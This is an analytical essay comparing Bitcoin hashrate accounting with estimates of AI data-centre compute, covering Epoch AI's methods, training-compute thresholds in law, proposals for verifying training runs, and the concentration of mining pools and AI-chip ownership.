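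The server overhead covers the processors, memory and networking in the same server as the AI chips, and the IT overhead covers computing equipment outside those servers. Epoch AI uses a combined value of 1.74 for many chips. If a building's chips are undisclosed, Epoch AI assumes the building contains the models its owner was buying about three months before it opened.

The Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI uses chips that Oracle owns, is one of the best-documented sites. Epoch AI has six estimates of each building's total power, some from company reports and others from its own cooling and chip models. The estimates range from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147. Its *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* lists 103 megawatts of IT power per building and about 50,000 Nvidia GB200 chips in the first building. That is 2.06 kilowatts of IT power per chip, or about 1.2 kilowatts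 for the chip itself after dividing by 1.74. At roughly 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, the first building has about 127,000 H100-equivalents, and all eight buildings have just over a million in total.

The estimated number of chips in the building depends on which of the six estimates is used. If the ratios stayed the same, 139 megawatts would mean about 47,000 chips and 190 megawatts would mean about 65,000.

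In September 2026, Oracle said it had handed over six of the eight buildings, totaling 618 megawatts, to its customer. That averages exactly 103 megawatts per building, which confirms the figure Epoch AI uses. But it is a weak test of the satellite method, because Crusoe, the site's developer, had already published that figure.

Dates are harder to predict than capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) forecast that Abilene would pass one gigawatt of total power in July 2026. The site was probably still short of that in September, because six buildings at 147 megawatts each total only 882 megawatts. Epoch AI now estimates that the last two buildings opened around 1 November.

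### How large the errors are

Epoch AI obtained the true cooling capacity in two cases, and its model was almost exactly right in both. Where it had another reference value, such as an estimate based on the number of chips, the model's predictions were between 77% and 118% of that value. Epoch AI calculates that 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. For an estimate of 100 megawatts, that range is about 71 to 140 megawatts.

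These figures may make the model look somewhat more accurate than it is, because Epoch AI reduced the largest errors by adjusting the model, partly to fit the same reference values. Product specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be as high as twice the prediction or as low as half of it, although Epoch AI has not seen an error that large in its comparisons.

The model also depends on analysts identifying the equipment correctly. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated a building's power at 1.5 gigawatts. They noticed the error because that figure was impossible for a building of that size. A similar mistake that only doubled the estimate for a smaller building would be harder to catch.

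Even a perfect estimate of power would leave the compute uncertain, because chips differ so much in efficiency. Three sites in Epoch AI's database show the difference:

| Site | Main chips | IT power | H100-equivalents | Per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Nvidia Blackwell | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon Trainium | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 790 |
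| Horinger, China | Huawei Ascend | 170 MW | 81,000 | 480 |

An analyst who knew the Horinger site's power but wrongly assumed that it had Nvidia's chips would overestimate its compute by a factor of 2.6. Mining analysts face a similar problem with old and new machines, although knowing who owns a data centre usually narrows down which chips it might have.

In late 2024, before Epoch AI released its data-centre database, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images reveal little about the number of chips, their type or their power consumption. The Federation of American Scientists report accepts that images cannot show chips but defends their use for tracking construction and roughly estimating capacity. Its author had worked on Epoch AI's database and so was not a neutral judge. Judging by the error figures published since, Heim and Pilz were probably too pessimistic about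 power capacity and largely right about chips. They were also right to distinguish capacity from consumption. A data centre's average draw is typically 60–80% of its capacity, according to Epoch AI, and a photograph of the cooling equipment does not show how much cooling the site needs on a given day.

### How much of the world's compute the sites cover

The database began in November 2025 with 13 American sites and about 15% of the world's AI compute. By September 2026 it had 86 sites and an estimated 44%, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page, and by late November it had 99 sites. Epoch AI estimates that the database covered 46% of deployed AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. The interval is wide because Epoch AI has to estimate both the compute at the sites it knows and the world total, which it estimates from chip sales.

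Sites below 100 megawatts are the most likely to be missing because they attract less news and are harder to recognise, but together they could hold a significant amount of compute. Coverage is also poorer outside the United States because many governments do not publish permits online, even though Epoch AI accepts smaller sites there. Some large buildings are also hard to assess. Amazon's standard data centre can house tens of thousands of AI chips without any obvious fans outside, and the cooling model does not yet work for it.

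The missing half can include chips in older data centres, which Epoch AI mostly leaves out, and chips waiting for installation. A low coverage figure is not evidence of deliberate concealment, which is a separate problem.

### What outsiders can see in China

Computing capacity is harder to estimate in China because outsiders have fewer documents to compare with the images. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, examines a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. The northern buildings had far fewer cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye concluded that they probably do not contain powerful AI chips. Four finished buildings in the other zones had dense cooling equipment, enough for 286 megawatts of IT power.

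The images also gave evidence of which buildings were running. Some showed what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower, and in others the fans had coloured "ghosts", which indicate movement. Three of the four buildings showed signs of operation by August 2026. For the fourth, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* record relies on a local government announcement that the building had passed a completion step in September, and allows three more months to install servers.

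Estimating the chips required more assumptions. Cottier and Bye used estimates of Huawei's sales to infer which models were available when each building opened, allowing four months between sale and use. They estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs, equivalent to 81,000 H100s. The 90% interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000, almost a factor of four.

The compute estimate depends heavily on the assumed share of racks in use. Epoch AI expects the four buildings to use 216 of their 286 megawatts of capacity once the last one opens, based on a reported rack occupancy rate of about 76% for the whole surrounding development area. If Huawei had filled all its own racks, the estimate would be almost a third higher, but the difference would not be visible from the roof.

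As a check, Cottier and Bye compared their chip count with Huawei's total sales. Analysts' figures suggest that Huawei had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026, so Horinger would have about 11% of them. This makes the estimate plausible, but the check can only rule out large errors, and it relies on the same sales data they used to help determine the chip types.

Outsiders can be even less sure who uses a Chinese site than which chips it contains. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* record describes another campus in Inner Mongolia, larger than Horinger, with an estimated 123,000 H100-equivalents. It lists the chips as only "possibly" owned and used by ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Outsiders can find large Chinese data centres and follow their construction quite well, but their estimates of the compute inside are rough.

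### How the uncertainty differs from mining's

Bitcoin's public hashrate included mines that researchers had never heard of, so they only had to guess which machines the miners used. A count of AI data centres misses any site that nobody has found. The only check on the total is the number of chips sold, but that is also an estimate, and Epoch AI also uses it to decide what is in the buildings. Agreement between the two counts is therefore weaker evidence than agreement with the hashrate would be.

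Analysts who estimate AI computing capacity do have some advantages. They often know who owns a building, and manufacturers publish the speed and rated power of their chips. A few companies also buy most of the hardware, so analysts can check several years of estimates against a single statement from Nvidia.

Several practices from the mining estimates should carry over to AI, although this is an inference from the two records, not a finding from either literature. The most important is publishing the method. Masanet and colleagues could show what was wrong with the forecast of two degrees of warming because they could rebuild it. Outsiders can examine Epoch AI's formulas and spreadsheets in the same way, but not the data-centre model of SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells its results to companies.

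Uncertainty ranges matter more for AI than they did for mining, because a rule might apply only above a certain amount of compute. If a government required every site with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents to register, regulators could not tell from the published range for Horinger whether it had to.

Neumueller used American import records to test assumptions about mining machines, and customs records for AI servers might show which countries the chips went to, which Epoch AI's sales figures do not. The destinations of smuggled chips matter most, but customs records would be least reliable for those chips.

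Finally, estimates need frequent and open revision. The Cambridge index took years to correct its weighting of old machines, but AI estimates can become outdated within weeks. In early November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranked Colossus 2, a SpaceX site in Memphis, second at 946 megawatts. By late November, it ranked the site first at 1,246 megawatts. Cottier and Bye had calculated that Horinger had 7% as much compute as Colossus 2, but the new estimate for Colossus 2 lowers that share to about 5.5%.

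## What a count of machines says about what they do

Even an exact count of the chips at a site like Colossus 2 would not show what its operators do with them. There is little doubt about what mining machines do, because a mining ASIC can only hash and earns nothing unless it runs. The main uncertainty is which coin a machine is mining, since a few smaller coins, such as Bitcoin Cash, use the same hash function as Bitcoin.

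The hashrate also measures work that miners have done, so a machine in storage adds nothing to it. A trained AI model carries no such proof of work, because nobody can tell from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, how many operations went into them.

### Where the world's AI chips go

An AI chip may train a frontier model, answer users' questions, rank adverts or stand idle, and no public record shows which. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates how much of the world's AI compute frontier labs had at the end of 2025. Manufacturers had by then sold about 20 million H100-equivalents. About 16 million of them were running if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. OpenAI had disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, which converts to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had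 roughly 20–30% of the world's working AI compute. Including the frontier labs inside Google and Meta, the share was probably still less than half.

Much of the rest went to cloud customers, smaller model developers and recommender systems, which choose the posts and adverts people see. A ranking of companies by the chips they own can therefore differ from a ranking by frontier AI work. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, more than OpenAI rented in total, but by outside estimates from mid-2025, only about half of Meta's computing went to frontier AI. Google had more than twice as much working compute as OpenAI, but around half of it served Google's cloud business, and Epoch AI could not tell whether Google DeepMind had more than OpenAI. Epoch AI describes all these figures as more tentative than its usual data.

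A data center's computing capacity is weak evidence of how it is used. Under the assumptions that Sastry and colleagues used for GPT-4, a training run of 10^26 operations, a figure that appears in several laws, would take roughly 3.9 million chip-days, or about 39,000 H100s running for 100 days. The Stargate campus in Abilene, with about a million H100-equivalents, could in principle finish such a run in four days. The building would look the same from above whether it completed more than ninety of these runs in a year or none.

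Spending figures have the same limitation. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's bill for compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion between July and September 2026. At an assumed price of $2.50 per H100-hour, a training run of 10^26 operations would cost about $235 million, or 2% of that. The other 98% could cover experiments, more training runs or service to customers, and outsiders cannot separate these uses. Anthropic has begun to publish how it divides its compute, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and plans to let outside evaluators monitor the figures. Companies disclose how they use compute less often than how much they have, but this disclosure is voluntary and covers only one company.

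### Why a fixed number of operations buys more each year

Several governments regulate the training run itself by setting a training compute threshold, a number of operations above which a legal duty applies to a model or its developer. A threshold is convenient because a developer can estimate how many operations a run will use before training starts, while nobody can test a model's capabilities until at least part of the training is done. But better methods and data keep reducing the number of operations a given capability requires.

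Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly this happens. Most benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so they first combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. They then assumed that:

capability = *k* × log(training operations) + *b*

Here *k* is the benefit of extra compute and *b* is the quality of the training methods. Ho and colleagues estimated an average *k* of 0.168 from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within a generation shared a training recipe and differed mainly in compute. Among the most capable models of each period, *b* rose by about 0.297 a year. Each year, developers could therefore reach the same capability with about one-sixth as many operations, a reduction by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168).

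Over two years, a sixfold annual gain compounds to a factor of 36. The table applies this and the other estimates to a model that needs 10^26 operations today:

| Efficiency gain per year | Operations needed after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1× (low end of the range) | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 6× (central estimate) | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 9× (alternative measure) | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^24 |
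| 50× (high end of the range) | 2 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^22 |

The alternative measure follows the models with the most efficient methods at each date, which are often not the most capable ones.

On the central estimate, a run that takes 39,000 H100s today would take about 1,100 two years later. Those chips and their servers would draw about 1.4 megawatts before networking and cooling, and Epoch AI's list of data centres already misses many sites below 100 megawatts. The same gain would let a developer who stayed just under a fixed threshold for two years improve its best model by about 0.6 units on the scale, slightly more than the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

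A regulator has to change the threshold over time, because a fixed one gradually fails whether it is meant to catch every model above some dangerous level of capability or to pick out only the leading developers. The first purpose requires lowering it by a factor of 36 in two years, while the second requires raising it, because the compute in the largest training runs has been growing four- to fivefold a year.

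The sixfold figure is very uncertain. The first two Llama generations imply gains of four- to fivefold a year and the third implies twentyfold, a difference that Ho and colleagues could not explain. They also assumed that efficiency gains are the same at every scale because they lacked the data to test this. Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help large runs more than small ones. In Davidson's invented example, a technique saves about 10% at 10^20 operations but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25.

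Small experiments show slower progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models with each year's public methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025, using at most 10^19 operations. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two multiply, that is a 44-fold gain in six years, or less than twofold a year. The experiment covered only pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, so it does not rule out the higher figure. But if gains are smaller in smaller runs, a developer trying to match today's frontier in two years would need more than the table's 2.8 × 10^24 operations.

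### The legal thresholds and Anthropic's disclosure

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission can amend the figure. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. New York also uses 10^26. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) reports that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, and lists the choice of which companies to cover among the decisions California still has to make.

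On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, which puts them below the American figure. He wrote that these included some models that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. These operation counts include reinforcement learning, according to a clarification from Anthropic cited in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum discussion of the news.

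Vladimir Nesov, who replied to backslashN, had made one of those public estimates, guessing that the Claude Opus 4 models took 3 × 10^26 operations, or about 50,000 H100s' worth of computing. In the reply, Nesov lowered the guess to about 25,000 H100s' worth. Such estimates are difficult partly because an H100 can perform twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so the same chips running for the same time can produce two different totals. California's definition counts operations without specifying their precision.

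Read literally, California's definition of a frontier model excludes most of the Claude models of 2026. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if even one of its models exceeded California's threshold, and Nesov thinks the largest, Mythos and Fable, probably did. Models between 10^25 and 10^26 operations would still be above the EU's threshold.

backslashN drew a more worrying conclusion for international agreements. One proposal, known as Plan A, would make advances in training methods public on the assumption that inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. If frontier models need less compute than people thought, smaller clusters that nobody watches could catch up sooner. Nesov answered that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require. On Nesov's guess, Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations, and methods three times as efficient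 would still need 10^26 to match it. That is a fair reply for now, but at a sixfold annual gain, methods improve threefold in a little over seven months.

Total compute matters even when individual training runs are small. Kaplan credits algorithmic progress for most of the recent growth in capabilities but calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it to discover and test better methods. A developer's total capacity may therefore be a better guide to its future models than the size of any single run.

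Some newer proposals rely less on the operation count. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes federal duties for developers whose models need more than 10^25 operations and who also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. It adds that a threshold based on capabilities might make sense as the compute needed for dangerous models falls. The financial test does not weaken as training gets cheaper, but it would exempt a small company that trained a dangerous model on a modest budget. California's government went further in November 2026, when *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommended baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent testing during and after training.

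OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Kaplan's data show that this measure can miss differences in capability. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but a lower score, 137 against 149. Kaplan also warned that a limit on loss alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has safety risks of its own.

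### What could stand in for proof of work

All thresholds based on operations depend on the developer's own count. To check it, a regulator would need evidence of what the chips had done. Researchers have proposed three main kinds: records of training, patterns in power and network use, and signed statements from the chips.

Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes the closest thing to a proof of work for AI training. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights held in the chip's memory. The developer would keep a full record of each training run, including the data, the code and intermediate copies of the weights. Inspectors would collect fingerprints from a random sample of chips, ask the developer to match each one to a declared run, and repeat parts of the run to see whether they get the same result.

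Inspectors would not need to check many chips. If a developer hides a training run on 5,000 of its 100,000 chips, and each of those 5,000 saves at least one fingerprint, then inspectors who check 90 chips at random have about a 99% chance (1 − 0.95^90) of finding at least one that was used in the run. This only works if the inspectors know about all 100,000 chips, so Shavit's plan also requires tracking chips from the factory onwards.

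Researchers have tested parts of this on small models. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Dami Choi, Shavit and David Duvenaud checked training records for models including GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Their methods caught every kind of forged record known from earlier research. Different chips round numbers slightly differently, so an honest repeat of a training run may not match the original. Megha Srivastava, Simran Arora and Dan Boneh solved this problem in 2024 for models with up to 117 million weights, using three types of Nvidia chip. Frontier models are thousands of times larger, and checking one would also mean handling chips that fail and restart during training.

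The fingerprints reveal very little, but repeating part of a run requires the developer's data, code and weights, which are its most valuable secrets. The two sides would therefore need a computer they both trusted, which is much harder to arrange between rival countries than between a company and its own government.

Monitoring power and network patterns is less intrusive. During a large training run, thousands of chips calculate at the same time, pause to exchange results, and start again, so their power use rises and falls together. Engineers from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia documented these swings with data from working systems in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025), because the swings had become large enough to threaten equipment on the electricity grid. Chips that answer users' questions work in smaller groups, exchange more data with the outside world and are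 busier when their users are awake. A cloud company, or an inspector with a meter at the right point, might be able to distinguish training from answering questions without seeing any of the customer's data.

The same engineers proposed ways to smooth out the swings, so this signal may weaken even if nobody is trying to hide anything. Reinforcement learning also makes training harder to distinguish from ordinary use, because the model generates many answers during training. In 2022 a group at MIT released labelled records from a university computing cluster so that others could practise identifying jobs from their processor and memory use. Those users had no reason to disguise their work, so success on these records would be weak evidence that the method would work on a developer who did. A correct classification would show when a company was training and roughly on what scale, which competitors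 would like to know, but it would not show what the model could do.

The third kind of evidence is hardware attestation. A chip contains a secret key from the factory and uses it to sign a statement about its identity and the software it is running, which an outsider can check against the manufacturer's records. Nvidia has offered this since the H100. In principle, a chip could attest that it was running an approved program that counts operations, and the regulator would learn the total without seeing the model or the data. (Checks on a chip's location would use similar features.)

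But Nvidia designed the feature to protect a customer's data from the company that runs the data centre. In verification, that company may be the suspect, and it has physical access to the machines. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that uses cheap equipment and physical access to a server to extract keys from its main processor. With those keys, they could also defeat Nvidia's attestation. Intel and AMD, which make the processors, consider such physical attacks outside the scope of what their products protect against. Attestation may therefore need seals, cameras or visits from inspectors to be reliable. It also requires every party to trust the manufacturer, which a foreign government may not.

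RAND's *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) concluded that governments could eventually combine six largely independent approaches, some built into chips, some using separate monitoring devices and some relying on people, such as whistleblowers. Most of the technology still needs extensive research. Until it exists, regulators will have to learn what AI chips are doing mainly from company reports, cloud billing records and staff who are willing to talk. Unlike Bitcoin's hashrate, which includes miners unknown to regulators, these sources and the technical methods cover only sites and companies that the regulator already knows about.

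## Mining pools and the difference between owning and controlling compute

The owner of a machine does not always decide what it does. Most Bitcoin miners leave part of that decision to a mining pool, and some of the largest AI developers rent their chips from cloud companies. Even the names that mining pools put on their blocks have not reliably shown who was in control.

### How a pool directs other people's machines

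Miners join pools because a miner working alone earns a very irregular income. At the hashrate of late November 2026, one of Bitmain's 2022 machines would find a block about once every 140 years. A pool combines many machines, so it finds blocks often and can pay its members regularly. It measures each miner's contribution by counting hashes that fail the network's target but meet an easier one that the pool sets.

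The pool's operator also decides what goes into each block. Its computers select waiting transactions and arrange them in a draft block, or template. They hash the transactions in pairs, then hash the results in pairs, until a single hash represents the whole list. *Block Template Similarities between Mining Pools* (b10c, 2024) explains that miners do not need the list itself. The pool sends each machine the block's first transaction, which pays out the reward, and about a dozen of the intermediate hashes. The machine's owner pays for the hardware and electricity but does not see most of the transactions in the block.

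Owners keep some power over the pool because they can move their machines elsewhere or sabotage the pool. In 2014 someone joined a pool called Eligius, collected payments for near-misses and threw away any complete blocks, according to the blog Hacking, Distributed (2014).

### GHash.io and the 51% scare

GHash.io, a pool owned by the company CEX.io, grew quickly in 2013 and 2014, partly because it charged no fees. In January 2014 its share of the hashrate passed 42%. Miners started to leave, and the share fell to 38% within a day, according to CoinDesk's *Bitcoin Miners Ditch Ghash.io Pool Over Fears of 51% Attack*. The share then grew again, and on 13 June the blog Hacking, Distributed announced that GHash had reached 51% over a 12-hour period and that Bitcoin was no longer decentralised.

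Miners find only about 72 blocks in twelve hours, and a pool with 45% of the hashrate would find more than half of them (at least 37) about one time in six. Luck was therefore a more plausible explanation than the blog argued. On the same day, CoinDesk's *BitFury Pulls 1PH/s of Mining Power from Ghash.io Amid Community Uproar* (2014) put GHash at roughly 48% and the next largest pool at 11%. Three days later, Freedom to Tinker's *Bitcoin Mining Now Dominated by One Pool* (2014) still put GHash above half. GHash probably did pass 50% briefly, though block counts over such short periods can't prove it.

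Miners and investors reacted within hours. BitFury, a company with large mines in Finland and Iceland, moved 1.5 petahashes (1.5 × 10^15 hashes) per second out of the pool and promised to move more over the next three days. *GHash commits to 39.99% hashrate cap at mining summit* (Pick, 2014) reported that Bitcoin's price fell by as much as 11% in 12 hours before recovering, but reported no suspicious activity on the network. However, *Hacking, Distributed* accused GHash of earlier using its hashrate to cancel losing bets at a gambling site.

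By mid-July GHash's share was down to about 31%, according to PYMNTS. CEX.io had meanwhile invited developers, investors and rival companies to a meeting in London. Its record of the meeting, *51% Discussion* (2014), states that none of the proposed technical solutions was ready to use. GHash instead promised to stay below 39.99% and to ask miners to leave if it came close. The promise was voluntary, and SiliconANGLE's *Did GHash.io deliver another empty promise?* (2014) pointed out that GHash had already broken a similar one in June. Even a 40% share is not especially safe. The recommended wait before accepting a payment was six blocks, and *Bitcoin Mining Centralization in 2025* (b10c, 2025) notes that a pool of that size has about an even chance of outpacing all the others over six blocks.

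Miners leaving GHash reduced its share of the hashrate much more than the promise did. Leaving was easy because a miner only had to point the same machines at another pool's server. Miners kept earning the same coins, and the main thing they lost was GHash's zero-fee service. Miners had also left Coinotron earlier that year, when it approached half of Litecoin's hashrate.

Freedom to Tinker used the term "coalition argument" for this idea that a pool's power lasts only as long as its members stay. The post described the argument as inconclusive, because a dishonest pool could use some of its gains to pay miners to remain. Gordon Mohr commented below the article that someone who really controlled half of the hashrate could hide it by running several pools under different names.

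### What the names on the blocks missed

Pools usually sign their work by leaving a short text tag in a block's first transaction. b10c used these tags and the pools' payment addresses to work out who had mined each block, then averaged each pool's daily share over 31 days. Mining had become much more concentrated since 2017:

| Period | Share of the top two pools | Share of the top six pools |
|---|---|---|
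| May 2017 | Under 30% | Under 65% |
| 2019–2022 | About 35% | About 75% |
| December 2023 | Over 55% | 90% |

These figures credit each block to the pool named in its tag. But a proxy pool passes on another pool's instructions under its own name, so blocks that the other pool designed carry the proxy's tag. In April 2024, b10c reported that several small pools sometimes had the same templates as AntPool, which belongs to Bitmain. To test this, b10c recorded 690,000 sets of instructions from 24 pools and pool configurations between June and September 2024, and compared the most recent ones every five minutes.

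The comparison used the intermediate hashes that pools send to miners. The first hash covers one transaction, the second covers two, the third four, and so on, so b10c gave the later ones more weight. Two templates that match on only the first seven of ten hashes score 12.5%. Two pools that were probably unrelated scored 1%, because their computers receive transactions at slightly different times. AntPool scored 99% with Poolin and 98% with BTC.com.

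Scores that high are strong evidence of a common source. The evidence for other pools was weaker. Braiins and AntPool scored 32%, which could mean that two separate computers were exchanging transactions directly. Nine pools with some similarity together had 37.6% of the hashrate, more than Foundry, the largest single pool. But b10c stressed that nobody had proved one entity was behind them.

In March 2025, AntPool and four other pools made the same mistake, which added to the evidence that they were connected. All five sent out instructions for invalid blocks that claimed a larger reward than the rules allow. According to b10c's *Invalid mining jobs by AntPool & friends during forks*, the developer who noticed this thought it made the connection obvious.

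Financial links were a less reliable sign of common control than similar block templates. An analyst found one transaction that spent rewards from AntPool, Braiins, F2Pool and other pools together, but F2Pool builds its own templates, and they did not resemble any other pool's.

b10c's 2025 study counted AntPool and ten smaller pools as one group, "AntPool & friends". On that basis, the top two had held 60–70% of the hashrate over the previous two years, and six pools had mined 96–99% of the blocks. The first proxies probably joined in late 2022, according to mainnet.observer's *AntPool & Friends*, so observers who relied on tags had the wrong picture for well over a year.

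### Recalculating the concentration of mining

More recent shares show how much the grouping of pools matters. In mid-May 2026, Hashrate Index's *Bitcoin Mining Pools Comparison* gave Foundry 30.82%, AntPool 15.07%, F2Pool 11.87%, ViaBTC 11.64% and SpiderPool 11.42%, with smaller pools making up the rest. The squares of all the listed shares add up to an HHI of about 1,640.

Seven of the listed pools belong to b10c's group: AntPool, SecPool, Luxor, Braiins, Binance Pool, Ultimus and Poolin. They contribute 262 points to the HHI when counted separately. Counting them as a single participant with 25.35% of the hashrate increases their contribution to 643 points, which raises the HHI by about 380 points, to about 2,020.

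| Mid-May 2026 | As labelled | AntPool group merged | SpiderPool added to the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-2 share | 46% | 56% | 68% |
| Nakamoto coefficient | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| HHI | 1,640 | 2,020 | 2,600 |

The merged figures depend on b10c's inferred list of members from April 2025. Pools also change partners, as Binance Pool did in August 2024 when it switched from SpiderPool's templates to AntPool's. The last column is hypothetical because b10c left SpiderPool out of the group for lack of evidence. When two rival blocks appeared in August 2026, the pools in the group did not all build on the same one. In *SpiderPool mines two blocks at same height 963853*, b10c (2026) suspected that Poolin was getting its templates from a different computer than AntPool, probably one connected to AntPool's.

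Random variation in block discovery has a smaller effect. The May shares match a sample of 438 blocks, or about three days, but a table on the same page covering about a week gives almost the same results, with a labelled HHI of 1,630 and a merged HHI of 2,060. Newer shares from Hashrate Index give a labelled HHI of about 1,620 and a merged HHI of about 2,150 by early October. By then the group had overtaken Foundry, with 32% of the hashrate to Foundry's 27%.

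American merger policy offers a rough standard for comparison. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), the 2023 guidelines lowered the HHI above which regulators may presume that a merger between competitors is illegal from 2,500 to 1,800, provided that the merger also raises the index enough. The Global Legal Post reports that the second Trump administration kept these guidelines. The pools' HHI is below 1,800 when they are counted as labelled and above it when the group is counted as one pool, so an analyst using this threshold could reach opposite conclusions from the same blocks. The threshold has no legal force here, because no merger has taken place and it concerns competition, not attacks on a ledger.

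### Can miners still leave?

These numbers overstate how much control pools have, because miners can switch pools as easily as they did in 2014. But miners have to know when they have a reason to switch and which pool to move to. In 2014, everyone could see GHash's share growing. A miner who left AntPool for Poolin today because AntPool seemed too large might still be working on AntPool's block templates.

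A newer protocol, Stratum V2, would reduce the pools' power without miners having to switch pools, because it lets them build their own block templates while still sharing rewards through a pool. In May 2026, Foundry, AntPool, F2Pool, SpiderPool and MARA Pool were among seven companies and organisations that joined the group developing it. They represented nearly 75% of Bitcoin's hashrate, according to CoinDesk's *Bitcoin mining pools with 75% of BTC hashrate join open standard* (2026).

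The protocol had existed since 2022 with little use, and joining a working group does not mean deploying its product. Miners would also have to run their own software to choose transactions, and the pool may not pay them extra for doing so. Ocean, a pool that already lets miners build templates, had less than 1% of the hashrate in April 2025 and about 3% in October 2026. If more miners build their own templates, the HHI of pools will overstate how concentrated control is, because a pool's name will no longer show who chose the contents of a block.

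### Who owns AI chips and who uses them

The owners of AI compute are fairly easy to name. At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the compute that Epoch AI tracked, up from 63% in early 2024. An earlier Epoch AI release put their latest share at about two-thirds and their 2024 share at about 60%.

Double counting probably explains the difference. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that, until a correction on 15 April, the "Other" owners category still included Nvidia chips also listed under Oracle. This made the world total about 5% too high. Correcting it would raise a share of 67.6% to 71% without any change in ownership.

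Google had about a quarter of the total and Meta about a tenth, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). If the other three companies split their combined 36% evenly, the HHI of ownership would be about 1,160, plus a little for smaller owners. An uneven split would raise the HHI, but by this measure ownership of AI chips is probably less concentrated than control of Bitcoin mining.

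In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimated how much compute five frontier developers used for research, training and serving customers at the end of 2025. The table compares this with what they or their parent companies owned, in millions of H100-equivalents:

| Developer | Owned by the company | Used by the developer | 90% range for use |
|---|---|---|---|
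| OpenAI | Very little | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 4.98 | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | Very little | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 2.31 | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | About 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

OpenAI ranks near the bottom by ownership and first by use, although its range overlaps with Google DeepMind's. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle are among the largest owners but do not appear in the table. Microsoft and Oracle are two of OpenAI's main suppliers, and Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google.

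The figures for use are less certain than those for ownership. For Google, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that about 69% of the chips the company owned were running. Epoch AI then guesses that DeepMind's work used 35% of the half that serves Google's cloud business and 57% of the other half, or 46% overall, and calls this step "significant guesswork". The estimate for Anthropic relies on a memo in which OpenAI, a rival, put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own. Anthropic's reported spending on cloud computing in 2025 was 42% of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips or rapid growth late in the year could explain why the two ratios differ, but so could an error in the memo.

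Some chips have no single obvious controller. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on its own chips, and OpenAI cannot move those chips to research. Counting them as OpenAI's could raise its total by up to about a quarter. An analyst has to decide whether to count such chips under the company whose model they run or the company that can reassign them, much as a mining analyst has to decide whether to attribute a block to the pool named on it or to the source of its template.

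### Why AI developers are less mobile than miners

A mining pool directs machines that belong to its members, so it loses control of them when the members leave, whereas a cloud company owns or leases its machines and keeps them when a customer leaves.

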